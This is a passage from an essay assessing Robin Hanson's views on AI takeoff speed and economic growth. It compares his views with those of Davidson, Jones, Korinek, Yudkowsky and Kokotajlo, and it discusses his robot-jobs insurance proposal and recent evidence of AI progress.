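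Since then, "slow" takeoff has come to mean something quite fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises Tom Davidson's estimate that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, compared this to skiing down Mount Everest, where each millimetre is only a little lower than the last. In 2023 Hanson estimated that the transition would take about a decade. He and Davidson are not very far apart on its length, but they differ much more about when it will start.

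Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* thanks 27 people for feedback, including Christiano, Yudkowsky and the economists Anton Korinek and Jakub Growiec, but not Hanson, who had debated the report's central question since 2008. This may be because Davidson was building a numerical model of computing power, research and automation, and mostly thanked people who worked on those subjects. Embarrassment over Hanson's posts about sex is an unlikely reason, because Davidson and Carlier had thanked him by name in February 2020, well after the press covered those posts. Attitudes may still have changed after the Munich cancellation later that year.

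### Economists arrive

Hanson was once unusual among economists for writing about machines that could do everything people do, but by 2026 many others were doing so. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, profiled Korinek, who moved from studying financial crises to AI in 2015 and now leads research at Anthropic. Korinek warns that fully automating AI research could set off explosive economic growth within three years.

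Jones, a Stanford economist who has also taken leave to work at Anthropic, is more cautious. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, a *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article that appeared in Chinese as Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, he describes the economy as a chain of interdependent tasks. The tasks that machines can't do yet are weak links that hold back the rest.

In a simplified example, making something takes 100 tasks of an hour each, and machines cut the time for some of them to almost nothing. Once machines do 50 of the tasks, the same people can make twice as much. At 90 tasks they can make ten times as much, and at 99 a hundred times as much. Because nearly all the gain comes from automating the last tasks, Jones thinks the effect could take decades to arrive. He also thinks that once AI has automated almost every weak link, growth could exceed 5% a year, compared with about 2% per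 person in the United States over the past 150 years.

Hanson had made a similar point to Open Philanthropy in 2016, saying that improving one of the brain's many modules does little for the whole. Nothing suggests that Jones got the idea from him, since economists have used weak links to explain other things. Hanson expects far faster growth eventually than Jones does, with the economy doubling every few months. At 5% growth, an economy doubles about every 14 years.

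In his introduction, Jones cites Dario Amodei, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and colleagues, and a paper by Korinek and two other economists for the view that machines will match people at every task. For the opposite scenario he borrows the phrase "normal technology" from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. He doesn't mention Hanson there, but he seems to have wanted recent examples. These works all date from 2024 or 2025, and Hanson's main works on the subject are much older.

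Of the eight works, three argue with Hanson at length: the debate book, Carlier and Davidson's study, and Carlsmith's essay. Bostrom builds on his growth figures and lists him in the bibliography. Christiano, Davidson and Jones introduce their subjects or thank their helpers without naming him, though any of the three may cite him later in the text. People who write about a particular claim of Hanson's still name and answer him, while those who write about takeoff or growth in general start with somebody else. The field may have grown past him, or a few authors may have preferred not to mention him. Davidson's earlier thanks are useful evidence for deciding between these explanations.

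### Scoring the 2008 debate

Some people still revisit the original debate to judge who was right. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post, searches the debate book for predictions that later events could test. The author kept to one document to avoid picking out either man's best or worst moments, and concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better than Yudkowsky." The author thought the result could range from a draw to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how readers weigh the topics.

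Hanson did best on the question of computing power. Yudkowsky had mostly emphasized finding the right algorithms, and had imagined a mind running on modest hardware, but deep learning took off largely because researchers ran old methods on much more powerful machines. One commenter objected that although people in 2008 might have invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, if they had had today's chips, they would probably also have got a long way with the paper describing it and no new chips. If so, hardware and ideas both mattered, and Hanson's advantage on this point is less clear.

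Hanson's judgment was weakest on Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. He admired it because he thought a system needs a lot of knowledge before it can learn quickly. By 2011 he allowed that Cyc might have too little content, or content in the wrong form. Language models later acquired far more knowledge from ordinary text. A commenter thought Hanson's view had implied that deep learning couldn't work at all, because intelligence would need custom engineering for each skill.

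They also disagreed about whether progress came from a few large insights or many small ones. The author sided with Hanson, citing a remark by Sam Altman of OpenAI that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A commenter replied that the idea behind the transformer was very simple and that the main difference between the two models was computing power. Both descriptions fit, depending on what counts as an insight. Another commenter reasonably complained that if people can still argue about how a prediction turned out, it may have been closer to astrology than forecasting.

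Yudkowsky thinks he did better than Hanson. Several LessWrong readers agreed with Hanson, and others agreed with the post. The reception was much more favourable than Hanson's complaints suggest. The post's author even endorsed Hanson's general method of relying on concepts that have already predicted things successfully.

### An AI policy that nobody took up

Hanson has had less success promoting his proposal for insurance against robots taking most jobs, which he also recommended in Quillette. In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* (2023), on Overcoming Bias, he explained how it would work. He wrote that he had long known many people who were very worried about AI, but had "yet to motivate any of them" to pursue this policy, the one he considered most obviously helpful.

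First, someone defines the event precisely. Hanson suggested that, before a set date, the share of people in the labour force would have to fall from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years. A financial firm then splits a share in a worldwide investment fund into two certificates. One becomes the share if the event happens, and the other if it doesn't. Workers buy the first kind and ordinary investors buy the second. Together the certificates are always worth one share, so the firm takes no risk. The prices would also provide a forecast. If the share cost $100 and the workers' certificate $2, that would imply that traders put the chance of the event at very roughly 2%.

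Hanson calculated that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk of losing it would cost about $300 a year. But that covers only one year's pay. Someone who never works again needs an income for decades, and at a 5% return, providing $30,000 a year takes $600,000, which would cost about $6,000 a year to insure. Workers might need less, since investments could earn far more after such an event, but Hanson's figure still makes the plan look cheaper than it probably is.

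Zvi Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer, objected that insured people would still suffer if mass unemployment changed society for the worse. Hanson answered that the more people had insurance, the less society would suffer. Those most afraid of AI also have a reason not to buy the insurance, since it would never pay out if AI killed everyone. People who worry more about jobs than extinction have less reason not to buy it, though Hanson noted that regulations might prevent firms from selling such certificates to workers.

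### Where he stands now

Hanson has written little about AI recently, and what he has written shows no change in his view of its dangers. In May 2025 he reported that newer data hardly altered his findings on job automation. In *The Promise of Polymath LLMs*, a 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, he was enthusiastic about a use for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, but repeated his view that rationalists had gone wrong on AI risk.

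Hanson proposed having LLMs search for contradictions between fields, as he recommends contrarians do. Someone who knows *N* fields can compare *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so a hundred fields give 4,950 pairs, far more than any one scholar could study. An LLM would check each pair for conflicts, replace conflicting bodies of knowledge with a consistent view, and start again. He thought this might produce "a huge burst of progress", though he wasn't sure that LLMs could reason well enough yet.

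This fits a little awkwardly with his long-standing argument that a single innovation seldom improves abilities across the board, since here he imagines one kind of system advancing nearly every field at once. He can hold both opinions because faster science isn't the same as an AI seizing power, and many firms would have such systems. But a reader who expects foom could fairly ask why AI research wouldn't be one of the fields to benefit.

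Hanson now blogs mainly about cultural drift and only occasionally about AI. In October 2026 he was looking for a few slogans for his work on cultural drift, and warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless they find a way to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation. His one post on AI that autumn, "Don't Other AIs", began with a chatbot's summary of how humans turn others into outsiders, so he still makes the accusation he made in 2023.

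That post drew 70 comments, while the eleven posts around it had a median of 12 and none had more than 28. It did not get an unusual number of likes, so readers were apparently more interested in arguing than in showing approval. A few people can produce 70 comments on their own, but the count suggests that Hanson's readers still respond when he does write about AI.

### AI progress as a reason to discount him

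Some of the evidence against Hanson's slow timetable now comes from a fellow economist, Jason Furman, who used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) says he believes about ten people using AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did under him. He had told a reporter that he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI over twenty of the staff. Friends and former colleagues disliked the remark, but he stood by it.

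The change has been greater in mathematics. In *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) told economists about an "existential crisis" among mathematicians after AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in the subject, and proved many other open conjectures.

AI has also become better at improving AI, the subject of the foom debate. In August, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported on PostTrainBench, a test of how well an AI system can improve an existing model with further training. The best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 23.2% in March 2026, and a system called Locus then reached 44.7%. With more computing power, Locus trained small models that beat the version human engineers had released. These results count against Hanson's dates. They count less strongly against his view of how progress happens, because the score roughly doubled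 every five months over several versions from different developers, with no single leap. Repeated doublings could still happen too fast for anyone to respond.

Alexander used AI progress as a reason to set Hanson aside in 2022, the year of Hanson's complaint. Others have since made a broader case against sceptics. *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* summarises an essay by the journalist Dylan Matthews, who concluded that he had dismissed AI forecasts in 2015 for bad reasons. He had assumed that mainstream institutions would react if AI mattered, that futurism is unrigorous, and that evidence deserves more trust than speculation. Forecasters such as Ajeya Cotra came closer to the truth than the consensus did, and when wrong, they tended to underestimate AI. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes most people as dismissive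 of language models in 2022.

Hanson only partly fits this picture. He took futurism seriously decades before most academics, and he extrapolates as boldly as anyone. If he made a mistake, it was extrapolating from surveys of researchers and the history of automation rather than from the growth of computing power, which was the better guide. Matthews also concluded that people should take seriously even ideas they think are wrong, which is a reason to read Hanson too.

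The comparison with Kokotajlo is more damaging, since the two men argued directly in 2022. Kokotajlo had published his year-by-year story of AI's future in August 2021, before ChatGPT. An interviewer for Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) checked it and found the predictions "frighteningly accurate". The catastrophe he expects has not happened, and being right about chatbots doesn't prove him right about coalitions of AIs. But the record so far favours Kokotajlo over Hanson on timing.

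Hanson has a reply from earlier booms. Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All Jobs*, a blog post disagreeing with him, quotes his observation that people loudly predict mass unemployment in every boom, while machines displace workers at a "pretty slow & steady rate". He would probably point out that Furman was describing what AI could do, while Hanson measures the share of the world's pay that goes to machines. Jones's weak links explain how AI's abilities could improve quickly while the economy changes slowly. World output has not begun to double every four years, so Christiano's test of a gradual takeoff is still unsettled.

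That reply is a better defense of Hanson's argument about gradual change than of his dates. If nearly all the gain comes when machines take over the last few tasks, a slow and steady record before then is weak evidence of how long that pace will last.

AI progress explains Hanson's reception since 2022 better than it explains the neglect he complained of in 2017 and 2019. It should also have reduced the audience of other sceptics, whatever their reputations. Matthews's account suggests that it did, because the assumptions he gave up were common among respectable people who had never written anything scandalous.
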